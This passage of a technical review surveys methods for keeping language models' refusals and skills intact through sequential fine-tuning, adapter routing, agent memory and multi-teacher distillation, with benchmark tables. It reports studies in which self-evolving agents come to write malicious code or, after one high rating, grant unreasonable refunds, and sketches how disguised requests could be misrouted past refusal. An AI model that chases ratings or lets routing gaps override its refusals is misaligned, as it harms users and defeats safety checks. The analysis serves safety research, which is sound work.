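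Conflict between gradients can matter in text models. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, trained models on several phrasings of the same instructions and found that for 57% of the weights, at least two phrasings pushed in opposite directions. Resolving these conflicts nearly halved the variation in results between phrasings when all the weights were trainable, with little effect on average accuracy. The usual conflict score would not have detected the conflict, because the gradients as a whole pointed in broadly similar directions. Sadrieh didn't test safety, and cites large studies in which ordinary multi-task training did as well as specialized methods once researchers had tuned how much each task counted. A developer who tries PCGrad should compare it with a well-tuned mixture of refusals and ordinary data.

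### Protecting safety across several domains

Safe LoRA (Hsu et al., 2024) corrects an adapter after training. It estimates what safety training changed by comparing the weights of a safety-trained model with those of its base version, then projects the adapter onto the subspace defined by the difference. SafeGrad works during training, removing the part of each task gradient that conflicts with a safety gradient. Both methods were designed for a single round of fine-tuning.

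SafeAnchor, whose corrective replay is described in the previous section, is meant for models adapted to one domain after another. Guo and colleagues start with 500 examples of refusals and helpful answers and compute a Fisher matrix for each adapter layer, including interactions between weights. They keep the main directions that account for 90% of the matrix's total variance, which took only about eight directions per layer out of as many as 131,072 dimensions. During training, they remove the part of the task gradient that lies along these directions, but allow some of it through in layers where safety seems less concentrated. A small KL penalty also keeps the model's predictions on the safety prompts close to those of the previous version. After each domain, they recalculate the safety directions and merge them with the old ones.

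The table shows the composite safety score and average domain skill of two models before and after training on medicine, law and code in turn.

| Method | Llama-2-7B: safety | Llama-2-7B: domain skill | Mistral-7B: safety | Mistral-7B: domain skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.4 | 38.2 | 88.7 | 40.5 |
| No protection | 43.6 | 62.7 | 39.2 | 65.3 |
| EWC | 52.1 | 59.4 | 48.8 | 62.1 |
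| Safe LoRA | 61.3 | 57.8 | 57.6 | 60.4 |
| SafeGrad | 67.4 | 59.2 | 63.8 | 61.7 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 | 82.6 | 63.8 |

EWC recovered less than a fifth of the lost safety in either model. Guo and colleagues describe it as protecting earlier tasks, so EWC might do better with importance estimates based on refusals. Safe LoRA had the lowest domain skill of the trained models in the table, perhaps because its correction comes after training, when the model can no longer learn the task another way.

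Projection accounts for most of SafeAnchor's advantage. Identifying the safety directions without using them left Llama's safety score at 44.2. Strict projection raised it to 79.6 but lowered domain skill by 4.2 points. Relaxing the projection in some layers raised safety to 82.4 and recovered 2.5 of those points. This result is more relevant to a deployed language model than the audit is, because here removing part of the gradient clearly affected the model's behavior.

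SafeAnchor's protection also lasted through two more domains, finance and science, with safety ending at 81.6, compared with 24.9 without protection. After the first three domains, the researchers tested Llama by adding automatically optimized strings of text to harmful requests. The model refused 78.4% of these requests with SafeAnchor and 54.6% with SafeGrad, though the attack was much shorter than usual.

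None of these tests measures over-refusal. SafeAnchor trains on refusals and may replay more of them, so part of its higher score could come from refusing too readily. The final refusal test and the check that triggers extra replay each use 200 HarmBench prompts, and Guo and colleagues don't say whether they are the same prompts. If they are, the final score is partly based on prompts that influenced training.

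### Protecting capabilities during safety training

The same technique can protect ordinary skills from a safety update. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate one gradient from 200 examples of helpful answers and another from 200 examples of truthful ones. They turn these into perpendicular directions and remove both from each safety gradient. The directions change during training, so the researchers recalculate them every 30 steps in SFT and every 5 steps in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

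The table shows Qwen2.5-7B before and after SFT on 10,000 safety examples. The last column shows the older remedy of mixing in 10,000 general examples.

| Test | Original | Ordinary SFT | With projection | With general data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks | 44.8 | 90.5 | 87.4 | 70.4 |
| Refusing toxic prompts | 16.0 | 64.2 | 57.6 | 26.6 |
| Short factual questions | 3.3 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
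| Following instructions | 64.3 | 57.3 | 63.0 | 53.4 |
| General knowledge | 73.5 | 72.0 | 73.2 | 69.9 |

Projection preserved most of the safety improvement and avoided most of the loss in instruction following. Training took 2 hours 56 minutes with projection, 1 hour 49 minutes with ordinary SFT, and 4 hours 5 minutes with the general data.

The paper's summary figure makes projection's advantage look clearer than it is. The average percentage change across ten benchmarks is 39.1% with projection and 33.9% without. The test of short factual questions accounts for more than this whole difference, because ordinary SFT's fall from 3.3 to 0.8 counts as a 76% loss. Without that test, ordinary SFT would have the higher average, 46.2% against 42.5%, mostly because it refused more toxic prompts. Sun and colleagues advise readers to look at the individual scores. They measured refusals only on harmful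 or offensive prompts, so their results don't show whether projection also avoids over-refusal.

### Why the guarantee can fail

Projection protects a behaviour only against very small steps. We can extend the two-task example to a longer run of ten steps with a learning rate of 0.1. The coding gradient stays at (1, 0), and the refusal loss has a curvature of 1 in every direction, so its gradient changes by exactly as much as the weights move.

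| Method | Change in coding loss | Change in refusal loss |
|---|---|---|
| No projection | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| Projection calculated once | −0.50 | +0.25 |
| Projection recalculated at every step | −0.21 | +0.01 |

The first projected step does almost no damage (0.0025), but ten steps with the same projection do a hundred times as much. By then the refusal gradient has turned to (−1, 0), directly opposite to the coding gradient. Recalculating the projection prevents nearly all of this damage, but coding improves less and less as the two gradients come to oppose each other.

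The drift that Springer and colleagues describe has the same cause, so they argue that a projection has to be updated as the safety directions turn. In SafeAnchor these directions turned slowly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.82 between the first and last sets, but not recalculating them after each domain still lowered Llama's safety score from 85.2 to 80.1. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, never recalculating during SFT lowered the score on short factual questions from 3.6 to 1.0 and on instruction following from 63.0 to 58.0, close to the results with no projection.

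The chosen directions can still be unreliable even when they are recalculated often. Springer and colleagues scored how far an update moved along directions important to safety. When they trained all the weights of two small models, the score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones, but it did so much less clearly with LoRA adapters. They suspect that adapters introduce new directions that the original model's Fisher matrix doesn't capture. Common optimizers such as AdamW can also undo the projection, because they rescale each weight's gradient separately. For example, if AdamW doubled the first entry of the projected gradient (0.5, 0.5), the step would damage refusal again.

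An update can also raise the loss on some members of a protected set while leaving the set's average loss unchanged. Suppose the refusal gradient is the average of (−1, 0.2) for malware requests and (0, 0.8) for poison requests. The projected coding step leaves the average refusal loss unchanged, but it raises the loss for malware by 0.04 and lowers it for poison by 0.04. Giving each category its own constraint would prevent this if the developer knew which categories to separate.

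Experiments with narrow reference data give mixed results. When Sun and colleagues protected only helpfulness during SFT, the score on short factual questions fell to 1.2, compared with 3.6 when they also protected truthfulness. Using only school mathematics problems as reference data kept the score at 3.4, so an unrelated set can sometimes protect more than expected. Developers can't rely on this for refusals, because a projection based on older requests may do nothing to preserve the model's response to new kinds of harmful request.

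## Keeping tasks apart with adapters, routers and external memory

Penalties and projections are meant to let tasks share the same weights. A developer can instead give each task some weights of its own and switch between them, an approach called task-aware gating. Training on code then doesn't change the weights reserved for medical advice. The hard part is working out which weights to use when a request arrives.

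### From separate networks to adapters

Progressive networks, which Rusu and colleagues introduced in 2016, add a new network for every task. The earlier networks stay frozen, but the new one receives their internal activations as input and so can reuse what they learned. The drawback is that memory use grows with each task.

Mallya and Lazebnik's PackNet fits several tasks into one network. After training on a task, it removes the smallest weights, then retrains and freezes the rest. The next task is trained using the freed weights. A stored mask records which weights each task may use. Eventually the network runs out of free weights. Hard attention to the task, by Serrà and colleagues, uses gradient descent during training to learn masks over whole units rather than single weights. It blocks changes to the connections between units that earlier tasks rely on.

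These methods prevent most forgetting by design, but at test time they need a task label, which live traffic lacks.

In language models, adapters have largely taken the place of separate networks and masks. A gated layer computes

output = (W + Σ g_t(x) B_t A_t) h

Here h is the input to the layer, W is the frozen original weight matrix, and B_t A_t is the adapter for task t. The gate g_t(x) sets how strongly that adapter acts on request x. If the developer knows the task, that task's gate is 1 and the others are 0. O-LoRA, a well-known method, sets every gate to 1, so the adapter for film reviews also alters answers about medicine. GainLoRA instead trains a small network to set each gate. These networks can also forget, so GainLoRA needs a second method to protect them.

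### Inferring the task from the words of a request

*Latent-LoRA* (Rahimi Azghan, Gudur and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a router that needs no gradient training. A language model starts by looking up a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Latent-LoRA averages the embeddings of all the tokens in a request into one vector, φ(x). After training a task's adapter, it sorts that task's vectors into clusters and centres a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution on each cluster. A task can have several clusters, so it can include both short factual questions and long passages. Every distribution has the same spread, estimated from the variation within tasks.

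When a request arrives, the router calculates how probable its vector is under each task's distributions and converts the results into gates:

g_t(x) = p(φ(x) | t) / Σ p(φ(x) | s)

The sum runs over all known tasks s. Since training never changes the embeddings, the old distributions stay valid as new tasks arrive.

Suppose there are two tasks, coding and medicine, with one cluster each. The probability of each task is then proportional to exp(−d²/2), where d is the request's distance from the centre of that task's cluster, in units of the shared spread. A request at distance 1 from coding and 3 from medicine gets a coding gate of 98%. At distances of 1 and 1.5, the gates are 65% and 35%, and the model blends the two adapters.

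A request at distances of 10 and 10.4 also gets a coding gate of 98%, although it resembles neither task. Because the gates have to sum to one, one of them can be close to one even when the request is unlike anything in the training data. Latent-LoRA has no rule for falling back on the original model when every distance is large, though a developer could add one. Averaging also discards word order and lets the longest part of a prompt dominate. If someone pastes in 900 tokens of code and adds 100 tokens asking for something dangerous, nine tenths of the average comes from the code.

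For each weight matrix it adapts, Latent-LoRA trains a 32 by 32 matrix that acts along the main directions of the original weights, with a penalty that discourages overlap between tasks. Each task adds about 82,000 weights to Llama-2-13B, compared with 6.55 million for standard adapters.

Rahimi Azghan and colleagues tested the method on two sequences of 15 tasks, with the labels hidden at test time. The table shows the final average score, followed by the forgetting, for one ordering of each sequence on T5-Large, an older and fairly small language model.

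| Method | Varied language tasks | Classification tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter, trained on each task in turn | 8.6 / 48.4 | 48.9 / 29.8 |
| EWC | 16.9 / 27.1 | 47.7 / 20.1 |
| O-LoRA (all adapters added together) | 27.9 / 17.2 | 71.3 / 3.4 |
| GainLoRA (learned gates) | 46.8 / 2.1 | 78.2 / 0.7 |
| Latent-LoRA | 48.6 / 0.01 | 80.0 / 0.6 |

When the researchers removed the router and simply added the compact adapters together, the score on the varied tasks fell from 48.6 to 33.3. Forgetting stayed at 0.01 on these tasks with Llama-2-13B, the largest model they tried. Because the adapters are frozen, a score can fall only if the router picks badly or blended adapters interfere with each other, so the low forgetting mostly means that these tasks were easy to tell apart. Rahimi Azghan and colleagues acknowledge that the router may confuse tasks with similar inputs, such as judging the sentiment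 of two kinds of review.

### Longer sequences with fewer clues

Yi, Xu and colleagues (2026), who study models that take images as well as text, argue in *Beyond Routing Saturation* that standard tests make routing too easy. Prompts in these tests often contain a phrase that appears in only one dataset, such as "Reference OCR token:", and the router has at most ten tasks to choose from. On one six-task benchmark, an existing router chose the correct adapter for 99.76% of requests.

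Their own benchmark, FLEX, has 34 tasks, with several datasets sharing each question format. They trained four adapter systems on it using a 7-billion-parameter model, then replaced the routers without changing the adapters. The table compares the original router with the best-scoring replacement and with routing based on perfect knowledge of the task.

| System | Right adapter ranked first: original | Best replacement | Score: original | Best replacement | Perfect routing |
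|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISCO | 64.0% | 80.2% | 50.3 | 54.9 | 60.0 |
| SAME | 75.3% | 86.4% | 50.2 | 54.2 | 58.2 |
| HiDe-LLaVA | 79.7% | 86.3% | 44.4 | 44.7 | 45.3 |
| PureLoRA | 83.8% | 87.7% | 54.6 | 56.1 | 60.0 |

The best routers ranked the wrong adapter first for about one request in eight. HiDe-LLaVA hardly benefits from better routing because it uses the router only in its top layer and averages all the adapters in all the other layers.

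Blending adapters can work better than choosing one. With PureLoRA's original router, using only the top-ranked adapter scored 54.3, while a well-tuned blend scored 56.3, even though the same adapter ranked first in both cases. Related adapters apparently helped when the first choice was wrong or incomplete.

Sharing weights between tasks can also reduce the harm from routing errors. In *Mixtures of SubExperts for Large Language Continual Learning*, Kang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) assign tasks overlapping subsets of a common pool of weights. Their router identified tasks less accurately as more were added, but the scores remained stable. On the TRACE benchmark, Llama-2-7B scored 52.8 with this method and lost an average of 0.5 points on earlier tasks. With GainLoRA, it scored 49.0 and lost 3.35 points. However, tasks that share weights can interfere with one another again.

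All these methods require task labels during training, even if they infer the task afterwards, but a developer with raw traffic has no labels at either stage. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this problem. Its system, LoRAuter, keeps up to 200 labelled examples of each task, finds the adapter that does best on them, and sends a new request to the adapters of the three most similar tasks. In a test with 48 tasks and an adapter trained for each, LoRAuter reached 101.2% of the matching adapters' score, which is best read as a tie because there were only 50 test questions per task.

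The researchers then replaced the task labels with automatically formed clusters of examples, and the results were about as good once they had chosen a suitable number of clusters. This suggests that a developer could sort traffic by similarity without naming the tasks. However, the adapters still came from cleanly separated datasets, and each example needed a correct answer so that the system could score the adapters.

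When Dhasade and colleagues removed the matching task and its adapter, the score dropped to 88.4%. It was 85.7% when they replaced their own adapters with 1,567 public ones, whose training data they didn't know. This robustness is impressive, but LoRAuter selects adapters by task score alone, so it would accept a public adapter that answers well even if that adapter had removed the model's refusals.

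### What a routing error costs

If 5% of requests go to the wrong adapter and it fails on 40% of them, these failures make up 0.05 × 0.40 = 2% of all requests. If the right adapters would have handled all the misrouted requests correctly, misrouting adds 2 percentage points to the failure rate. If they would have failed on 10% of them, it adds 0.05 × (0.40 − 0.10) = 1.5 points.

The second factor, the harm done by using the wrong adapter, varies widely. Yi and colleagues took six mix-ups that PureLoRA often made and forced the model to use the wrong adapter every time. On average, the score was 12.5 points lower than with the usual blend. The largest drop, 45 points, came from confusing two sets of image categories. In another case, both tasks involved answering everyday questions about pictures, and the wrong adapter scored 2 points higher than the blend. Routing accuracy is therefore a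 poor guide to the damage unless the developer also knows which tasks the router confuses.

Routing errors may be most common on the requests where they do the most harm. In a hypothetical deployment, harmful requests make up 1% of traffic, and the model complies with 2% of them under the right adapter and 40% under the wrong one. If the router misdirects 5% of harmful requests, the model complies with 3.9% of harmful requests overall. If hostile users learn to disguise their requests so that half are misrouted, that rate rises to 21%, while the router's overall accuracy falls by less than half a percentage point.

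Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework paper without experiments, make the same point about routers that choose between cheap and expensive models. Such a router can predict quality well on average and still send the most dangerous cases to a cheap model. They argue that a router is also a safety policy and should consider how serious a mistake would be, as well as how difficult the request looks. They also want the system to be able to escalate a request after drafting an answer, in case the first route proves inadequate.

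### Why refusal can't live in one adapter

A router can recognize coding or medicine by its vocabulary, but requests that the model should refuse occur across subjects. The model has to refuse to write malware in the middle of a programming session and to give a poison recipe in the middle of a short story. None of the routing experiments above measures refusal, so the difficulties that follow are inferences from how gates work.

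If the developer puts refusal in its own adapter, the router has to recognize every harmful request before that adapter can act. A request for a password-stealing program looks mostly like a coding request, so the router might set the gates to 70% for coding and 30% for refusal. At 30% strength, the refusal adapter might not make the model refuse, and the model might write the program with only slight hedging.

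Leaving refusal to the frozen original weights avoids that dependence on the router, but adapters can still weaken refusals because they change the output of the layers they are attached to. This can happen even when the fine-tuning data is harmless, so each adapter needs its own safety test. Blending adds to the testing, because a system that blends three of 48 adapters has 17,296 possible combinations, before counting different proportions.

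*Routing-Based Continual Learning for Multimodal Large Language Models*, by Mohta, Ak and colleagues (2025), contains a small hint of this side effect. Their original model identified hateful memes with 65.4% accuracy. With an adapter trained for captions, logical relations or film genres, all unrelated to hate, accuracy was between 63.0% and 64.5%. The drops are small, and recognizing hateful content is different from refusing to produce it.

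Mohta and colleagues' router works on tokens rather than whole requests, which matters for prompts that span two tasks. Each adapter j has a routing vector v_j. The developer freezes the finished adapter and then trains this vector for 100 steps on the same task. At every token, each adapted layer calculates

s_j = v_j · u

where u is the layer's current input, and applies the adapter with the highest score. One answer can therefore use a writing adapter for its first paragraph and a coding adapter for the program that follows. After four tasks, a model with 8 billion weights scored 83.3% on logical relations between pictures and sentences, compared with 65.4% after ordinary training in sequence and 84.7% after training on all four tasks together. On questions about documents, it kept almost all of its original skill (89.3% against 89.7%).

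Switching adapters partway through an answer could strengthen or weaken refusal. If a user asks for a farewell letter from a chemist, including the recipe for the poison, a router that selects one adapter based on the whole prompt may use the writing adapter throughout. A token-level router could switch to a chemistry adapter when the recipe begins, and that adapter may refuse more or less reliably than the writing adapter. In both cases, the writing adapter produces the opening words, where refusal usually begins. In this system, the top-ranked adapter acts at full strength on every token, so the original model never generates a token alone.

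The most practical remedy is probably to teach refusal in every adapter, by mixing refusals and harmless borderline requests into each task's training data. Choosing the wrong adapter then matters less, because any of them should refuse. But coding and refusal examples again compete within the same small set of weights. Gating separates coding from medicine far better than it separates either from safety. A separate classifier that checks requests and replies, whichever adapter is used, would add a second safeguard.

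### Storing experience outside the weights

A developer can also leave all the weights alone and let the system keep notes. After each task, the system writes a short lesson to an external memory. When a new request x arrives, it retrieves the most relevant lessons M(x) and places them in the prompt, so the reply comes from

y = model([x; M(x)])

A lesson from one task can change the model's behaviour on another, even though the weights stay the same.

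In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents, which are models that act through tools such as a web browser. One type of agent used a fixed memory built in advance from 812 harmless web tasks. The other added lessons to its memory as it worked through 106 harmless tasks. Both retrieved three items from memory at a time. The researchers then tested both on BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful browser tasks.

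To check whether longer prompts alone were responsible, the researchers also replaced the memories with additional instructions of the same length. This control applies to the memory built during use. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests.

| Model | No memory | Memory built in advance | Memory built during use | Longer instructions, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
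| GPT-4o | 37% | 50% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 23% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 61% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 53% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 77% | 79% | 68% |

Claude's rise from 17% to 23% is six more harmful tasks out of 100, which would be weak evidence by itself. But the rate rose on all three of the study's benchmarks for all seven models tested with a memory built in advance. These models are far larger than most in the fine-tuning experiments, so in this respect the evidence extends to large systems.

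The control rules out length as the main cause. However, the extra instructions, which GPT-4o wrote, included clarifications and constraints, and they lowered Claude's harmful compliance on household tasks from 30.1% to 26.8%. Some of the gap between memory and control may therefore come from these instructions making the agent more careful.

The memories contain advice about how to complete tasks. In one household example, the agent was asked to pour water on an alarm clock and turn it on. It received lessons such as focusing on objects relevant to the task and finding an object before using it. These lessons are harmless in themselves, but none of them is about when to stop. Agents that retrieved seven or nine household lessons behaved less safely than those that retrieved one or three.

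Annotators read the cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. For GPT-4o on BrowserART, they attributed half to generic procedures and 45% to advice that was harmless in its original setting but dangerous in the new one. In the remaining 5%, the memory had helped the agent format its output correctly, so it could finish a task it had failed before. On household tasks, these formatting cases made up 27% of the total for GPT-4o and 39% for Claude, so part of the increase in unsafe responses there reflects greater competence rather than greater willingness.

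Real users would also give an agent harmful tasks, which would enter its memory. Zhao and colleagues added experience from 50 such tasks. Memories of carrying them out raised harmful compliance further. Memories of refusing them kept compliance down, even when mixed with memories of compliance, but the agents then succeeded less often on harmless tasks. The researchers interpret this drop as over-refusal, though they didn't count refusals. Replaying safe answers had a similar side effect on Mistral, so moving the examples from the training data to the prompt doesn't remove the trade-off.

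### When one good rating changes the agent

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect in a coding agent built on the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder. The agent worked through a standard set of software repairs three times and summarized its successful strategies. With those summaries in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of requests to write malicious code, down from 99.4%, and produced working harmful code for 20.6%, up from 0.6%. It neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining 25%.

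Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision helped only partly. The refusal rate recovered to 66.9%, and the rate of successful harmful code fell to 13.1%.

Shao and colleagues also tested whether an agent could learn from its memory to seek approval. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the ratings they had earned. In one case, calming patients down had earned high ratings, and the agent advised a gunshot victim to breathe deeply. Several leading models took the highly rated but wrong action in more than 60% of cases, and none did so without the memory. Because the researchers designed the histories to be misleading, these rates are weak evidence of how often the problem would arise in ordinary use.

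A simulation of customer service came closer to live traffic. The agent behaved safely for 50 rounds. Between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed. The researchers concluded from the logs that it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings. This is the same failure as training on users' hearts, except that a single rating was enough. The researchers measured safety with only ten test questions on one model, so the exact timing is uncertain. An abrupt change is still plausible, because one memory can appear in the prompt every time a similar request arrives, whereas a weight update averages over thousands of conversations. A developer who relies on memory therefore has to screen individual entries, since a test after each weight update would miss the change.

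### What deletion can undo

Abbas and colleagues recommend storing new information in memory first and changing the weights later and less often, only once the information has proved stable and the new weights have passed regression tests. Their main reason is that the developer can correct or delete a memory without retraining the model. Repairing weights is harder. When Shao and colleagues gave extra safety training to a model that had trained itself on its own coding tasks, its share of safe answers rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

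Emptying the memory completely restores the original agent, since the weights never changed. Deleting one bad entry may not, because an agent that keeps learning bases new lessons on actions that old ones influenced. If it started granting refunds in round 55, the lessons from every later round may recommend refunds too. To trace which entries followed from which, the developer needs a record of where each came from and what the agent had retrieved at the time. Deletion also can't undo any training on conversations from those rounds, or recall a refund or an email that the agent has already sent.

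Deleting an adapter removes its effect cleanly only if nothing else depends on it. In progressive networks, later networks take the activity of earlier ones as input, so removing an early one would break its successors. PackNet's later tasks similarly reuse earlier weights, as do the overlapping subsets of Kang and colleagues. Separately stored adapters on a frozen model are much easier to remove. But if the router can choose only among adapters, it will send requests for the deleted task to the next most similar adapter instead of the original model. The drop in LoRAuter's score to 88.4% gives an idea of how much skill is lost this way, but no one measured the effect on refusals.

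A developer also can't remove one user's data from an adapter without affecting the rest. If a coding adapter was trained on 10,000 users' conversations and one user asks for deletion, the developer has to retrain the adapter without that user's data or discard it and lose what it learned from the other 9,999. Retraining the adapter still takes far less compute than retraining the whole model. Using smaller adapters, for instance one for each month's traffic, would reduce the retraining needed for each deletion but make it harder for the router to choose the right adapter.

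## Which methods hold up in large language models

Researchers have tested most of these protective methods on models with fewer than 15 billion weights. Companies deploy models many times larger, in which interference may be milder and some of the methods may cost too much.

### Model size and interference

The most direct evidence that interference weakens with size comes from Huang and colleagues. Besides the simple regression tasks described earlier, they trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights on ordinary text and added a made-up task, in which the model had to predict how any two of 100 random tokens compared in a hidden order. In the runs that measured interference, they inserted 100 examples of the task every 100 batches.

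The cosine similarity between the task's gradient and the gradient of the unrelated text was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the model with 20 million weights and 0.00008 ± 0.02 in the model with one billion. Larger models also retained more of the task between its appearances.

A positive similarity should help the task, according to the one-step formula. Huang and colleagues count it as interference because it varied widely from batch to batch, so the text moved the task's weights more or less at random. They explain the drop by arguing that a larger model can learn the common tasks almost completely, so the gradients of those tasks shrink and stop overwriting the rare one. Geometry may also contribute, because larger models have more weights per neuron, and two random directions in a space of n dimensions have a typical cosine of about 1/√n, or 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000.

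The measurement covers selected neurons in the first layer, during pre-training, on a task with three-token examples. It does not show whether fine-tuning a finished model does less damage as size grows, whether refusals benefit, or whether the trend continues in much larger models. Shenfeld and colleagues saw little sign that damage shrank with size when they fine-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion weights.

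Strong conflict between tasks can occur in models with more than one billion weights. In *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation*, Chen, Ou and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights for role-play, which cut its average score on nine general tests from 53.4 to 30.9. They then tried to restore the general skills while preserving the role-play, and the gradients for these two goals opposed each other for most of the training. The same happened in a model with 8 billion weights they had specialized in medicine.

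When every batch trained the role-play model on both goals, its general average recovered to 43.8. It reached 49.1 when the researchers alternated three steps for general skills with one for role-play and focused on the examples that needed the most correction. The role-play score also rose, from 42.9 to 45.0. A larger model probably has more capacity for unrelated tasks, but that may not help much when two tasks call for different answers to similar prompts, as helping and refusing often do.

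### What the methods cost at 70 billion weights

A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB at two bytes per weight. The table gives rough estimates of the resources needed to protect such a model.

| Method | Extra memory | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | 280 GB during training | Gradients for a few hundred examples |
| Replaying text, 10% of training tokens | Under 0.1 GB | 11% more training |
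| Matching the reference model on the same replay | 140 GB during training | 15% more training |
| 48 adapters and a router | 20 GB while serving users | 0.3% per token for each active adapter |

EWC, which pulls important weights back toward their old values, needs 140 GB for the importance estimates and another 140 GB for the old values in a model with 70 billion weights. Training all the weights with AdamW typically takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 1,120 GB, for the weights themselves, their gradients and the optimizer's records. EWC therefore increases memory use by a quarter. With 80 GB per processor, the developer would need 18 processors instead of 14, before counting the memory for the text being processed.

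Replay mainly adds computing time. If old examples make up a share r of the training tokens, they increase computation by a fraction r/(1 − r) over training on the new tokens alone. For an update on 100 million new tokens, a 1% share adds about 1 million tokens, a 10% share adds 11 million, and a 50% share doubles the training. Matching the reference model's outputs also requires keeping the frozen model in memory and running one forward pass through it for each replayed token. A forward pass takes about a third of the computation of a full training step, so a 10% share then adds about 15% to the computation instead of 11%.

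The adapter figures assume the layout of Llama 3 70B, with rank-16 adapters on the main matrices of all 80 layers. Each adapter then has about 207 million weights and takes up 0.4 GB. A router that only averages token embeddings adds almost no computation, but serving becomes more complicated because requests in the same batch may need different adapters. The developer could avoid this by merging each adapter into its own copy of the model, but 48 copies would take up 6,720 GB.

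Many large models are now mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many separate blocks of weights. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 250 billion weights, of which 15 billion act on any one token. EWC stores two values for every weight, so it would need 500 GB for each set of values. The computation for replay depends on the active weights, so replaying a token would take about a fifth as much computation as in the 70-billion-weight model.

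This design could also make EWC's importance estimates less reliable. Solar Open 2 sends each token to 8 of 320 experts per layer, so some experts might process very few tokens from a sample of a few hundred refusals. EWC would then leave those experts free to change, even though a later update might route harmful requests through them.

### Mixing domains or training them in sequence

A developer who uses reinforcement learning in many domains can mix them in every batch or train on one after another. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, describe a mostly sequential pipeline for an Nvidia model with 30 billion weights, 3 billion of them active. They prefer to train in sequence because they can tune the settings for each domain. Sequential training also wastes less computing time, since a mixed batch has to wait for the domain whose answers take longest to generate and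 check.

After supervised fine-tuning, the model spent about 180 steps learning to follow instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. It then trained for about 70 steps on a mix of 55% multiple-choice science questions, 30% tool use and 15% structured output. The team combined these three because the mix harmed no benchmark and the answers took similar amounts of time to generate and check. The remaining stages were distillation from several teachers and training on human preferences, long documents, competitive programming and software engineering.

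Interference determined much of this training order. Training on instructions lowered human preference scores, while preference training barely affected instruction following, so the team taught instructions first and repaired the drop in preference scores later. In the one-step formula, interference is symmetric only between gradients computed at the same weights, and whole training stages start from different weights. Yang and colleagues used a different order from the one in Nvidia's previous model and warn that no order is best for every model.

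The model retained instruction following, the first skill it was trained on. It scored 83.1% on IFBench after the first stage of reinforcement learning and 82.9% after six more. Other skills fluctuated, and some stages shortened the model's reasoning, which could hurt its mathematics. The main results compare the finished model with models that differ in both data and training, so they can't show how much the order of the stages helped.

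They also don't include a test of refusals. Only about 4,000 of the more than 26 million supervised fine-tuning examples were safety examples, and none of the later stages was devoted to safety. The pipeline is therefore good evidence that a trained skill can survive a long sequence of training stages, but not comparable evidence that safety behaviour can.

### Combining specialists through distillation

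Nvidia's third stage used multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). The developer first trains several specialists, usually from copies of the same model. A student model then answers prompts from every domain, and the specialist for each prompt's domain scores the student's answer token by token:

a_t = log π_teacher(y_t | h_t) − log π_student(y_t | h_t)

Here y_t is the student's token and h_t is everything before it. If the teacher gives the token a probability of 60% and the student gives it 20%, the score is about +1.1, and training makes the token more likely. The calculation is the same as in self-distillation from a user's message, except that the teacher is a specialist instead of the model with hindsight.

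Nvidia used three teachers. The mathematics teacher was the model right after supervised fine-tuning, so the student recovered lost skill from an earlier version of itself. The second teacher had trained on human preferences, and the third had completed the two earlier stages of reinforcement learning. In 52 steps, MOPD raised the score on difficult chat prompts from 71.5 to 85.5 and on creative writing from 40.6 to 71.0. Preference training from the same starting point reached 80.7 and 71.2, respectively, after 160 steps. However, the 52 steps don't include training the preference teacher.

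Upstage used the method on a larger scale. After supervised fine-tuning and mixed reinforcement learning, it trained twelve specialists, including one for safety and one for abstention, and combined them through MOPD. The student learned from the teacher's probabilities for all 196,608 tokens in the vocabulary, not just the one it had generated. There was no reward to average over a group of answers, so the student generated only one answer per prompt, and the same amount of generation could cover more prompts.

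Twelve teachers of this size take up 6,000 GB at two bytes per weight. Upstage stored them in ordinary computer memory and loaded them one at a time onto the processors that did the scoring. Since only one teacher scored each prompt, the scoring computation did not grow with the number of teachers. The system also reduced data transfer 48-fold by sending 4,096 internal values per token instead of a score for every vocabulary entry.

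The benchmark tables compare Solar Open 2 with its predecessor and with other companies' models, but not with its own specialists, so it is unclear how much of each specialist's skill it retained. In a blind comparison on 835 turns of Korean conversation, Solar Open 2 had some of its widest leads over DeepSeek-V4-Flash in alignment, honesty and safety. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether Solar Open 2 refuses as reliably as the safety specialist did.

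### A comparison under similar budgets

According to *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (Qiu, 2026), DeepSeek-V4 replaced mixed reinforcement learning with a single joint distillation stage, while GLM-5 went through its training stages in sequence and then learned from the final checkpoint of each. Neither model's report compares joint and sequential training under the same budget, so Qiu compared them on a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

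Five public specialists served as teachers for logic, mathematics, code, safety and instruction following, in that order. Without protection, the student learned from each in turn. With replay, it also revisited prompts from earlier domains, using its own version from the previous stage as the teacher. With recovery, the developer saved the student after every stage and used the saved versions as teachers in a final round. A joint version learned from all five specialists throughout.

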